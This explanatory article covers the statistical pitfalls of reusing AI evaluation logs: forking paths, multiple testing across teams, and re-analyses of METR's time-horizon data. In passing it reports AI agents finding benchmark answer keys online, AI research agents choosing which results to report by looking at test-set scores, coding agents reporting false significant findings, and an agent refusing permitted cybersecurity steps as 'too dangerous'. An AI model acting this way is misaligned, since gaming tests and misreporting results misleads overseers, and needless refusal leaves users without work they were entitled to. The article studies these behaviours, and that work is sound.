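# Pitfalls of reusing AI model output datasets to test new hypotheses

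## What it means to reuse model outputs for a new question

Secondary analysis means using existing data to answer a question other than the one it was collected for. Social scientists and epidemiologists have long done this with censuses, surveys and health records. AI researchers now do it with the stored outputs of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For example, one team runs several models through a set of tasks to see which solves the most, and publishes the records. Another team later searches those records for signs that the models lie, refuse tasks or notice that they are being tested.

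Definitions of secondary analysis vary a little. *Layers of translation*, a study of public health practice, repeats a standard one that requires a research interest "distinct from that of the original work". Researchers who return to their own old data with a new question are therefore doing secondary analysis too. *Open and reproducible science practices in psychoneuroendocrinology* uses a broader definition that includes any reanalysis of previously analysed data, which "often" involves a new question but doesn't have to. The narrower definition is more useful for model outputs because most of the risks come from the change of question.

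Rerunning a study's own analysis is different from secondary analysis, which uses the study's data to answer a new question. In a rerun, a second person checks the original computation with the same data and code. One data release can serve both purposes, as *An empirical assessment of transparency and reproducibility-related research practices* points out for the social sciences. In AI, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) comes with scripts that regenerate every table and figure in the paper, and with all the responses of the three models it compares. Running the scripts checks the paper, but using the responses to study how reliable the models' confidence is in each language is secondary analysis.

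Unlike researchers running a new experiment, those who reuse data cannot change the experimental manipulations or the sample size, as the psychologists Mertens and Krypotos (2019) note in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*. This is a serious limitation when the data are model outputs. If the first team never ran the same task with and without a line telling the model that it is in a test, no later analysis of the records can make that comparison.

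### What people reuse

The least detailed material is the table of benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and its results table usually has a row for each model and a column for each task or dataset. This table is enough for quite a lot of research. For example, *SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) used only raw scores to find small subsets of a benchmark that preserve the ranking of the models and predict the scores of models left out of the search.

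*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) takes its results from two public leaderboards and covers eight benchmarks. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. The study was limited to the results available, and seven of the eight benchmarks had results for only 13 to 38 agents each, built on just two scaffolds.

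Agent logs are much richer, because each one records a model run's inputs, outputs, tool calls, settings and scores. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and shared every log. The logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

*WildChat* (2024) is a corpus of 1 million conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public, who got free access in exchange for agreeing to the anonymous collection of their chats. According to Ai2, the research institute that hosts the corpus's website, the models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Researchers didn't choose the prompts, and most have no answer key, so the corpus is good evidence of what its users asked for but hard to use for comparing models.

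### What one log contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts. Execution is the loop of reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. The transcript is the sequence of messages and actions in one run.

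Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), shows how much a good log can hold. Going by UK AISI's *Log Files* and the field-by-field reference in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the file for one evaluation includes:

- the task and its version, the dataset, the model, the date, and the versions of the code and software packages
- the model's generation settings, and any limits on messages, tokens, time or cost
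- for each attempt at a task, the input, the target answer, the full message history, the events along the way, the final output and the score
- errors, retries, the limit that stopped the run (if one did), token counts and timings

Even this record is incomplete. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests to the model's provider only for the first few calls and for calls that fail. Scores can also change after the run. When a reviewer corrects one, the file keeps the old value and records who changed it and why, so a later user has to decide which score to analyse. Kirgis and colleagues add that an agent's instructions come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, and that piecing together what the agent saw can take real work. Many public archives hold far less, and a missing field can make a later question impossible to answer.

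### Why not just run the models again?

The most obvious reason to reuse model outputs is to save money. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their runs, and they left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected running it to cost about another $20,000. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a study of agents that operate robots, reports over $120,000 in model fees at list price, not including the cost of graphics processors.

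Old logs are cheap to download but can be expensive to analyze, since a language model usually has to read them. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), 24 agent runs cost $14.36 to produce, and grading them once cost between $9.81 and $80.92, depending on the grading system. Kirgis and colleagues consider this objection to reusing logs and answer that a judge model reads a transcript only a few times, whereas an agent has to process its context again at every step. They are probably right about long, costly runs. But the 24 runs were short and cost an average of 60 cents each, and for runs like these a researcher might do better to pay for new ones.

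Stored outputs are also all that anyone will have of a model once its company withdraws it. Even a model still sold under the same name may have changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) without notice, and that resellers such as OpenRouter could serve differently compressed versions under one name.

Other behaviours are rare. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent located the answer key online. A few dozen new runs might well include no such case.

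The last common reason to reuse model outputs is to check whether an evaluation worked. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a set of cybersecurity exercises on which a model scored unexpectedly low. The transcripts showed that the agent had sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, so the low pass rate partly reflected unwillingness rather than inability. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for a round of customer-service evaluations when they found in the logs that the scaffold's worked examples included actual benchmark items, and they had to drop that scaffold's results.

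### The case against scores alone

Kirgis and colleagues argue from cases like these that a pass or fail result is too little evidence for the conclusions people draw from it. An agent can pass by taking a shortcut or fail because a tool was missing, so its score may misstate what it can do. Even an accurate score may not predict how the agent performs in real use. An agent can also take a harmful action on its way to the right result.

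Kirgis and colleagues use τ-Bench Airline as their worked example. In it, an agent playing a customer-service worker talks to a customer simulated by another model, looks things up in a booking database, and has to follow a written policy. The researchers took results for 13 models and used a strict measure, roughly the share of tasks an agent gets right five times out of five. After reading the logs, they judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine of these, the answer key conflicted with the airline's own policy, so an agent could fail by obeying its instructions. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

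That doubling is less striking than it looks. Kirgis and colleagues started their search from tasks that almost every agent failed, and the two averages imply that agents scored under 2% on the half the team removed. Removing that half has to roughly double the average, so the significance of the doubling depends on whether the tasks really are faulty. There is decent evidence that they are. The team checked each task by hand, and a group at Amazon that had separately examined the same benchmark flagged 20 of the same 25.

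Kirgis and colleagues' other finding makes a better case for reading logs. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is instructed to push for something the policy forbids. They had a language model mark every run in which the agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same benchmark score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to be talked into breaking the policy. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, so the fourfold estimate is imprecise, but the scores alone would not have revealed even a rough version of this difference.

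Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks are meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so evaluators need to know whether the agent would still succeed if the setup changed slightly. They are answering the objection that outcomes matter, not methods, so a success counts even if the agent reached it in an unforeseen way.

### An invented archive and some basic statistics

Suppose a team tests 4 models on 30 tasks and runs each model on each task 10 times, which gives 1,200 transcripts. To measure task success, the team records a pass or fail for each one. A later researcher downloads the transcripts to study whether models refuse more often when a transcript contains signs that the model is being tested.

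Such signs do appear by accident. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, had shown the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which was noticed only later. The question is also a common one. UK AISI lists refusals and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is in a test) among the things to look for in Inspect transcripts. But the invented archive has no column for either, so the researcher has to label all 1,200 transcripts by hand or with a scanner, a program or language model that labels transcripts for a given behaviour.

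Suppose the refusal rate is higher where there are signs of a test. Models vary from run to run, so some gap would probably appear even if the signs made no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect and the other assumptions of the statistical test held. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. When there is no effect, a single statistical test planned in advance will still give a significant result about one time in twenty, and such a result is called a false positive. Because the calculation assumes that there is no effect, a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that the hypothesis has a 3% chance of being wrong, though people often misread it that way.

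A small p-value also doesn't explain the gap. Suppose that most of the transcripts with signs of a test come from tasks about breaking into computers. Models may refuse those tasks because of their subject, with or without the signs. The subject is then a confound, a second difference between the compared groups that could produce the result by itself. Adding more transcripts of the same kind would shrink the p-value but leave the confound in place. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against making causal claims from logs unless the study is designed like an experiment.

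It also matters when the researcher settled on the question. Exploratory analysis uses data to find a hypothesis, while confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis with a method, both fixed before the researcher sees the relevant results. *Current best practices and future opportunities for reproducible findings using large-scale neuroimaging*, which covers large collections of brain scans, describes hypothesis-driven work on existing data as possible and even common. Dubois and colleagues therefore seem too strict when they call an analysis exploratory if the logs already exist and hypothesis-driven if someone creates logs to answer a question.

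Reuse makes it easy to mix confirmatory and exploratory analysis. In *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis*, Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues (2022) warn that rich datasets allow many analyses, and that researchers may run several and report the most publishable without quite meaning to. With the invented archive, a researcher who writes down the hypothesis, the definition of a refusal and the statistical test before opening any transcripts can do a confirmatory analysis. Another might read a hundred transcripts first, notice that refusals seem to cluster around the word "benchmark", and then test that hunch on all 1,200. Both tests produce a p-value, but the one-in-twenty error rate doesn't apply to the second, because the hunch came from some of the same transcripts.

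## How choices made after seeing the logs produce false positives

The data's influence on a test is harder to notice when the researcher formed the hypothesis before reading the transcripts than when the transcripts suggested it. The hypothesis "models refuse more when they can tell they are in a test" doesn't specify which runs to include or what counts as a refusal, and people often decide those details after seeing the results. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that this can inflate the false positive rate even for a researcher who runs a single test and isn't hunting for a result.

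### How one test can have the error rate of several

The one-in-twenty error rate of a planned test is how often it would produce a false positive over many hypothetical repetitions of the same study when there is no real effect. This rate is correct if the researcher would have run the same test in every repetition. If different data would have led the researcher to a different test, some repetitions would have produced false positives through those other tests, and the true error rate is higher than one in twenty.

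Gelman and Loken set out four ways of working:

- The researcher uses a standard test that leaves nothing to choose.
- The researcher picks one test from several and registers the choice before seeing the data.
- The researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.
- The researcher runs many tests and reports the best result.

Forking paths are the analyses that a researcher could reasonably have chosen had the data looked different. Running only one test doesn't show that the researcher would have run the same test on other data. According to Gelman and Loken, researchers who hear this criticism think they are being accused of running many tests and reporting the best, and they truthfully answer that they ran only one.

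"The Garden of Forking Paths" gives the made-up example of a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when the problems are about health care or about the military. The theory is that context matters, with Democrats doing better on health care problems and Republicans on military ones. A pattern that appears only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would one that appears only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher also has to turn a seven-point scale of party identification into groups, and can include independents or leave them out. One hypothesis therefore corresponds to many statistical tests, and the researcher's choice among them can depend on the data without the researcher noticing.

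Choosing which group to test after seeing the data inflates the error rate. Suppose that 15 of the invented archive's 30 tasks involve coding and 15 involve web research, and that signs of a test have no effect on refusals in either group. The researcher plots the refusal rates and tests only the group with the more striking gap. That test comes out significant whenever either group would have given a significant result. If the two groups are independent, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost double the nominal 5%, even though the researcher ran only one test and reported one p-value.

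Gelman and Loken find it implausible that researchers who wrote down no plan would have done exactly the same analysis whatever the data looked like. They compare two studies of the menstrual cycle that different teams published in the same psychology journal in the same year, one about wearing red or pink and the other about voting. The clothing study compared days 6 to 14 of the cycle with all other days, while the voting study compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. The clothing team called its choice standard practice, but either choice would have seemed standard.

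Researchers might also reply that a paper should report what they found, so different data would have led to a different paper. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for this view, but they argue that anyone who holds it has to give up the usual interpretation of the p-value.

Gelman and Loken admit that it is awkward to criticise a paper for what its authors would have done with other data. Their argument shows that the reported p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, but it can't show that a particular finding is false. How much weaker the evidence is depends on the study. They say the problem would not be huge with large effects, large samples and accurate measurement. It is worst when effects are small and measures are noisy, as is the case for many behaviours that people look for in transcripts.

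### Where a log analysis forks

Consider the question about refusals again. Before testing it on the invented archive, the researcher has to make at least these choices:

- **Models.** Keep all four, or drop one that almost never refuses anything.
- **Excluded runs.** Keep the runs that crashed or hit a message limit, or leave them out.
- **Outcome definition.** Count only outright refusals, or also count runs in which the agent declines one step and carries on.
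- **Label threshold.** If a scanner gives each transcript a refusal score from 0 to 1, call it a refusal above 0.5 or above 0.8.
- **Subgroup.** Use every task, or only the tasks that a model might plausibly refuse.
- **Statistical model.** Compare the two refusal rates directly, or fit a model that allows for differences between tasks. This choice can matter a great deal: several models fit METR's data on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and their forecasts differ.

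Either option is easy to justify in each case. A crashed run may have ended before the agent could refuse, which is a reason to drop it. But dropping runs throws away data, and the crashes may not be random.

Most of these choices concern how to prepare the data, and a researcher might not think of them as part of the analysis. A student suggested to Gelman that choices about preparing data and choices about analyzing it were different problems. Gelman (2018) replied in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* that he saw little difference, since both give the researcher a way to get a different result.

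*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty such choices, from how to word prompts to whether to retry refusals, exclude them or count them as a separate category. Someone who reuses logs can't change the prompts or the retry policy, but can still choose how to parse the outputs, what to exclude, which outcomes to analyze and which statistics to use.

### How often 32 specifications give a false positive

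If the researcher fixes the statistical model in advance, the other five choices, with two options each, give 2⁵ = 32 specifications. A specification is one complete set of choices about data, measures and statistical model.

If there is no effect, each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive. If the 32 tests were independent, the chance that all of them avoided one would be 0.95³², or about 19%, so the chance of at least one false positive would be about 81%. For n independent tests, that chance is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

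The 32 tests aren't independent, because they use many of the same transcripts. Suppose 228 of the 1,200 runs crashed. A test on all the runs and a test on the 972 that didn't crash share most of their data, so a fluke that makes one significant will usually make the other significant too. If the transcripts are independent of each other, the two test statistics have a correlation of about 0.9, and the chance that at least one test is a false positive is about 7%, compared with 9.75% for two independent tests.

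Overlap has the same effect on the full set. If every pair of the 32 test statistics had a correlation of 0.8, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%, and with a correlation of 0.9 it would be about 17%. Real specifications would have a mixture of correlations, so neither figure is a prediction. The chance can't fall below 5%, because each test has that error rate on its own. It is above 5% if some datasets would make one specification significant but not another.

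These percentages apply to a researcher who would accept a significant result from any of the 32. A researcher who glances at the data and then makes one reasonable choice will have an error rate between 5% and that maximum. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because it depends on what the researcher would have done if the data had been different.

The usual correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 32 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, though it is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. It also requires the researcher to know how many tests they could have run.

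### One research question, 2,430 specifications

To show how far such choices can move a result with language models, Vaccaro ran a simulation about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The simulation combined:

- nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama)
- three system prompts, which gave the model a human-like persona, an incentive or nothing
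- three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer
- three ways of delivering the anchor
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers, which either stayed in or came out

Multiplying these gives 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro computed an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if it pulls the estimate towards itself. Human studies typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6. The simulated values ran from below zero, meaning the models' estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could pick specifications that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse. Vaccaro points out that the researcher could even present a favourable selection as a robustness check, by reporting that three models from different families all show the effect.

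The width of this range is a slightly misleading measure of false positives. Some of the spread is presumably noise, but some may reflect real differences in how models respond to anchors and in how much anchoring each question produces. The range can't separate the two. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether models show anchoring. The simulation does show that a result from one small part of the design is poor evidence for a general claim about language models.

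Of the six choices, only the outlier rule is ordinarily an analysis choice. The other five concern the experiment's design. But someone who downloaded the finished records could filter them by model, prompt, anchor, delivery and question, which would make all six analysis choices. An archive with a more varied design therefore offers more ways to select a result.

### Specification curves, and who chooses the specifications

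One response is to run all the reasonable specifications and report every result. A specification curve shows them in a single chart. The upper half plots the estimates from smallest to largest, usually with their margins of error, and the lower half marks the choices behind each estimate. Readers can see whether the estimates mostly agree and whether one choice, such as dropping a particular model, accounts for the disagreement.

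*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) drew such a curve from analyses by AI agents. The agents used US election survey data to test whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked in people who watch more TV news. Every agent had to estimate the same quantity. Even after an AI auditor removed the runs with clear methodological failures, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The agents differed in how many background variables they adjusted for, which regression method they used, how they calculated standard errors and whether they pooled survey years.

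Human analysts also reach different conclusions from the same data. In an earlier study that Bertran and colleagues describe, 29 teams used one dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

The analyst chooses what goes into a specification curve, so someone who lists 32 specifications may have left out the choice that matters most, either to protect a result or because it never came to mind. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) measures how much a list can miss. Bertran and colleagues had sorted their agents' decisions into a fixed list of categories, and about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered didn't fit. In one case, a decision outside the list changed the conclusion.

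A list of possible choices can also be too long because it includes invalid ones. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent lists the possible choices for a published paper, and another rejects the invalid ones before anyone has seen an estimate. Other agents then run and check the analyses. Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a management journal, with 1,755 estimates in all. For one paper, every valid specification produced an effect in the published direction, but only 30% were statistically significant. For two others, no valid specification produced a significant effect in the published direction.

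Screening matters because listing a bad analysis among the options doesn't make it evidence. In three of the ten papers, the screening agent rejected the paper's own main choice. In the invented archive, if refusing tends to end a run early, dropping the runs that ended early removes many of the refusals. A specification curve that gives "keep" and "drop" equal weight would then average a sensible analysis with a flawed one. Someone still has to decide which analyses are valid. Gao and Xiao had an AI agent decide using written criteria, which makes the decisions easier to inspect but doesn't make them correct.

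Gelman prefers to analyse and present all the relevant comparisons, ideally in a multilevel model. This model estimates the comparisons together and pulls the noisy ones towards the average, so extreme results from small groups become less extreme. This uses the data better than picking one comparison and correcting its p-value, but it still covers only the comparisons the analyst thought relevant.

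Agreement across a specification curve can also be misleading. All 32 specifications may show a clear gap because they share a confound, such as hacking tasks that models refuse solely for their topic.

### A re-analysis that kept the signs and changed the sizes

Even a preregistered study can leave an analysis choice open. Baumler and colleagues had 81 people edit a language model's drafts to sound more like their own writing. The researchers measured the similarity between texts with LUAR-MUD, a model that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its style. They released the logs but not the analysis code, so Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, had an AI agent rewrite the analysis from the logs and the published description.

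All seven preregistered effects came out in the same direction as in the original and remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A correlation between how similar people felt a text was to their own style and how similar LUAR-MUD rated it was 0.244 in both versions. The effect sizes matched less well. The measure was Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

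| Preregistered hypothesis | Original *g* | Re-implementation *g* |
|---|---|---|
| H1a | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| H1a′ | −0.56 | −1.17 |
| H1b | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| H1c | −1.43 | −1.07 |
| H2a | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| H2b | −0.69 | −0.59 |
| H2c | 1.14 | 0.85 |

Maier and colleagues trace the changes in H1a′, H1b, H1c and H2c to one missing detail. These four hypotheses involve a text's average similarity to texts from other participants. The original paper doesn't fully specify whether to average over all pairs of texts at once or to calculate one value for each participant first. The re-implementation uses one value for each participant.

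That is probably most of the explanation, since the four largest changes are in these four rows, but it can't be all of it, because the other three effects also changed slightly. Maier and colleagues note that the original paper doesn't specify which version of LUAR-MUD it used, and a different version could shift every number a little. They also write that H2c matched the original exactly, but their own results show 0.85 against 1.14.

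Nobody in this case chose an average to get a better result. The effects kept the same direction in each version, so readers can be fairly confident that editing changes style. But the estimated sizes depended on the version, and one effect doubled. If the effects had been closer to zero, the choice of average could have determined which were significant.

### When an AI system chooses what to report

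Researchers increasingly hand the whole analysis to AI agents, which can try many versions of it in minutes. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for selective reporting in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write the paper. Machine-learning researchers keep some data aside, called the test set, to measure final performance. If they use it to decide which result to report, the reported score will tend to be too high.

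For each of 20 research projects, Luo and colleagues took five candidate results that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then made a copy and reversed only the test scores, so that in the copy the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test scores would choose the same candidates from both sets.

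Both systems chose differently when the test scores were altered. Over 200 trials in each condition, Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores 78.5% of the time from the original sets and 43.5% of the time from the altered ones. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82% to 31.5%. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores from the original sets, but chose it 49% of the time when that candidate had the best test score.

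This is good evidence of selection after the fact, because only the test scores changed. Such selection is very hard to spot in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify which projects had this problem. It was right 53.5% of the time with the paper alone, which is close to chance, and 70% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Both systems are now old, but newer agents have a related problem. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't fix the error rate because they had also chosen which tests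 to count after looking at the data.

Unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of what it found. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly its choice depended on the data:

1. The agent finishes its analysis and leaves behind the code, along with a p-value, *p*.
2. The researchers run that code on many random subsamples of the data. They put the subsamples with a p-value of *p* or lower in a "favourable" group and the rest in an "unfavourable" group.
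3. They reset the agent, have it analyse subsamples from each group from scratch, and record how often it picks the same analysis again. Call these rates *a* for the favourable group and *b* for the unfavourable group.
4. The corrected p-value is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If the agent picks the analysis equally often in favourable and unfavourable subsamples, the correction leaves the p-value unchanged. If *p* is 0.03 and the agent picks the analysis in 60% of favourable subsamples and 25% of unfavourable ones, the corrected value is about 0.069, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the method reduced the false positive rate to about 5%.

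The method needs many extra runs of the agent, and it works badly if the prompt is so open that the agent rarely picks the same analysis twice. It also assumes that the data did not influence how the researcher wrote the prompt. If a person reads the agent's first answer and asks it to try a different subgroup, that choice also depends on the data, and rerunning the agent will not detect it.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports weaker evidence that agents adjust their analyses to fit a hypothesis. Two coding agents were told to choose, from the defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. The share of significant negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and the margins of error overlapped. The instruction mainly changed the verdicts that one agent wrote about its results. With only 20 runs in each group,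 the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on the estimates.

Bertran and colleagues found a larger effect in about 5,000 runs on three datasets. Agents whose prompts encouraged them to search hard for support judged the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents whose prompts called it implausible. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a much smaller difference.

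A likely reason for the very high rates in Gunsilius and colleagues' experiment is that the agents could choose what to look for as well as how to test it. In the other two experiments, the researchers had fixed the hypothesis. Someone who asks an agent to find something interesting in the invented archive leaves both choices to the agent, and so runs the higher risk of a false positive.

### Many teams testing the same dataset

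A public archive adds another source of false positives, because each team corrects only for its own tests. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson et al., 2020) illustrates this with a dataset of three variables. One researcher tests two relationships and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.025, so only the first result is significant. If the first researcher instead tests one relationship and publishes the data, and a second researcher tests the other, neither applies a correction because each has run only one test, and both results count as significant.

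Thompson and colleagues simulated 100 tests on data with no real relationships and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Without correction, there was almost always at least one false positive, and the formula for independent tests gives a probability of about 99.4%. They then compared three rules for tightening the significance threshold as tests accumulate. The "alpha" in the rules' names is the usual symbol for this threshold.

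**Alpha-debt** sets each test's significance threshold at 0.05 divided by the number of tests so far, which gives 0.05 for the first test, 0.025 for the second and 0.0005 for the hundredth. Each new team faces a stricter threshold because of the earlier tests, but nobody revises old findings. The chance of at least one false positive therefore grows slowly. For 100 tests, it is at most about 0.26, the sum of the thresholds.

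**Alpha-spending** divides a fixed budget of 0.05 among all the tests that anyone will ever run. In the simulation, each test gets half of what is left, so the thresholds are 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on. The overall chance of a false positive stays below 5%. But by the tenth test the threshold is about 0.00005, and only a very strong effect could pass.

**Alpha-investing** also starts with a budget of 0.05 and sets each test's significance threshold at half the current budget, but a significant result increases the budget and a nonsignificant one reduces it. The first threshold is 0.025. When each significant result adds 0.05, the second threshold is 0.05 if the first test was significant and about 0.012 if it wasn't. This rule controls the false discovery rate, roughly the share of reported findings that are false.

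Thompson and colleagues want a rule to meet three goals. Data producers shouldn't lose anything by sharing, anyone should be able to use the data, and the false positive rate shouldn't rise with reuse. They conclude that no rule can meet all three:

| Rule | No cost to sharing | Open access | Stable false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-debt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alpha-spending | No | No | Yes |
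| Alpha-investing | Yes | No | Yes |

If the total risk of false positives can't grow, the original team has to leave some of the 0.05 budget for later users, which makes its own findings harder to establish. Every careless test also uses up some of what remains, which is a reason to restrict who may run one. If the original team uses the full 0.05 and everyone else tests freely, the total risk will rise. The "yes" for alpha-investing under sharing looks generous, since with the simulation's settings the first team would face a threshold of 0.025 as well.

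Alpha-debt is the most practical of the three for public logs because it needs only the number of earlier tests. Alpha-spending needs every threshold already used, and alpha-investing needs every result in order. Even the number of tests is hard to find because researchers often don't publish tests that found nothing. If only the successful tests were recorded, alpha-investing would keep loosening the threshold until it was too lenient. Undercounting the tests does less harm under alpha-debt, which would still be stricter than no correction.

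Thompson and colleagues also tried the rules on real data, testing measurements of the brain's outer layer in 68 places against 182 measures of behaviour. Correcting for all 12,376 tests at once left two significant findings. Treating each behaviour as a separate study and correcting only within it left 30 or 44, depending on the correction. Alpha-debt left an average of 2.8 with the studies in random order. Nobody knows which of these relationships are real, so some of the extra findings could be true. But an increase from 2 to 30 or more is hard to defend when it comes only from treating the same tests as separate studies.

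The most serious objection came from the paper's reviewers, in comments the journal published. They asked why the number of unrelated tests other people have run on a dataset should matter when a researcher has a precise hypothesis supported by theory and other data. Taken literally, correcting for every earlier use would mean that a study of refusals needs stronger evidence because someone else once used the same logs to study spelling mistakes.

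Thompson and colleagues largely accept this. They reply that correction applies within a family, a group of tests that share one error rate because they address the same or related questions or are part of one open-ended search. A researcher who can explain why a confirmatory question is distinct from the earlier ones can use the ordinary threshold. They reject the idea that a new paper, a later date or a different team is enough to start a new family, because anyone could then avoid correction by waiting a week or asking a friend to run the next test. Their rule of thumb is to ask whether the tests would have formed one family if one person had run them all at once.

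By that rule, a team studying refusals in the invented archive doesn't need to correct for an earlier study of spelling. If five teams each test whether signs of being tested increase refusals, each using its own definition of a sign, their tests belong to one family. The rule is harder to apply when a team's question is new but came from reading the earlier papers. Thompson and colleagues rejected a reviewer's suggestion that each team could use the ordinary significance threshold on its own random 10% of the data, because published results from the rest would still influence how the team designed its analysis.

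## METR's time-horizon data: several models fit, and their forecasts differ

METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its chart of the results is some of the best-known evidence on how fast AI is improving. At least six outside analyses have reused the data since 2025. Several of the models in these analyses fit the data about as well as METR's own, but their estimates differ widely on how agents perform at very high reliability and when agents will reach distant milestones.

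### What METR collected and why

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. To express an agent's ability in human terms, they timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then ran AI agents on the same tasks.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the current version of the data. It has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, which METR groups into 79 families. Typically about four engineers make timed attempts at a task, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. Each agent attempts a task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a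 fail. The data have one row per attempt, giving the agent, the task, the result and the task's human time.

METR's statistical model turns these rows into a single number for each agent. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, sets out the formula, which is equivalent to:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The other two numbers, *h* and β, are fitted to the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Plotting *p* against the logarithm of *t* gives an S-shaped logistic curve.

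The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's first estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about one quarter, which corresponds to a β of about 1. An agent with that slope and a 50% horizon of one hour would pass 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks.

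A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent takes, and agents usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than a human would. An agent's chance of success can also differ between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

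METR then plots each agent's horizon against its release date. In the first release of the data, the 50% horizon grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months. The data suit this purpose well because the tasks cover a wide range of lengths and 50% is the easiest level to estimate. The re-analyses use the same data for more demanding purposes.

### A constant chance of failure

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord (2025) proposes that agents fail more often on longer tasks because they have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life.

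The ratio between the two horizons follows directly:

1. An agent passes a task of length *h* half the time, so it passes a task of length 2*h* a quarter of the time. In general, *p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*).
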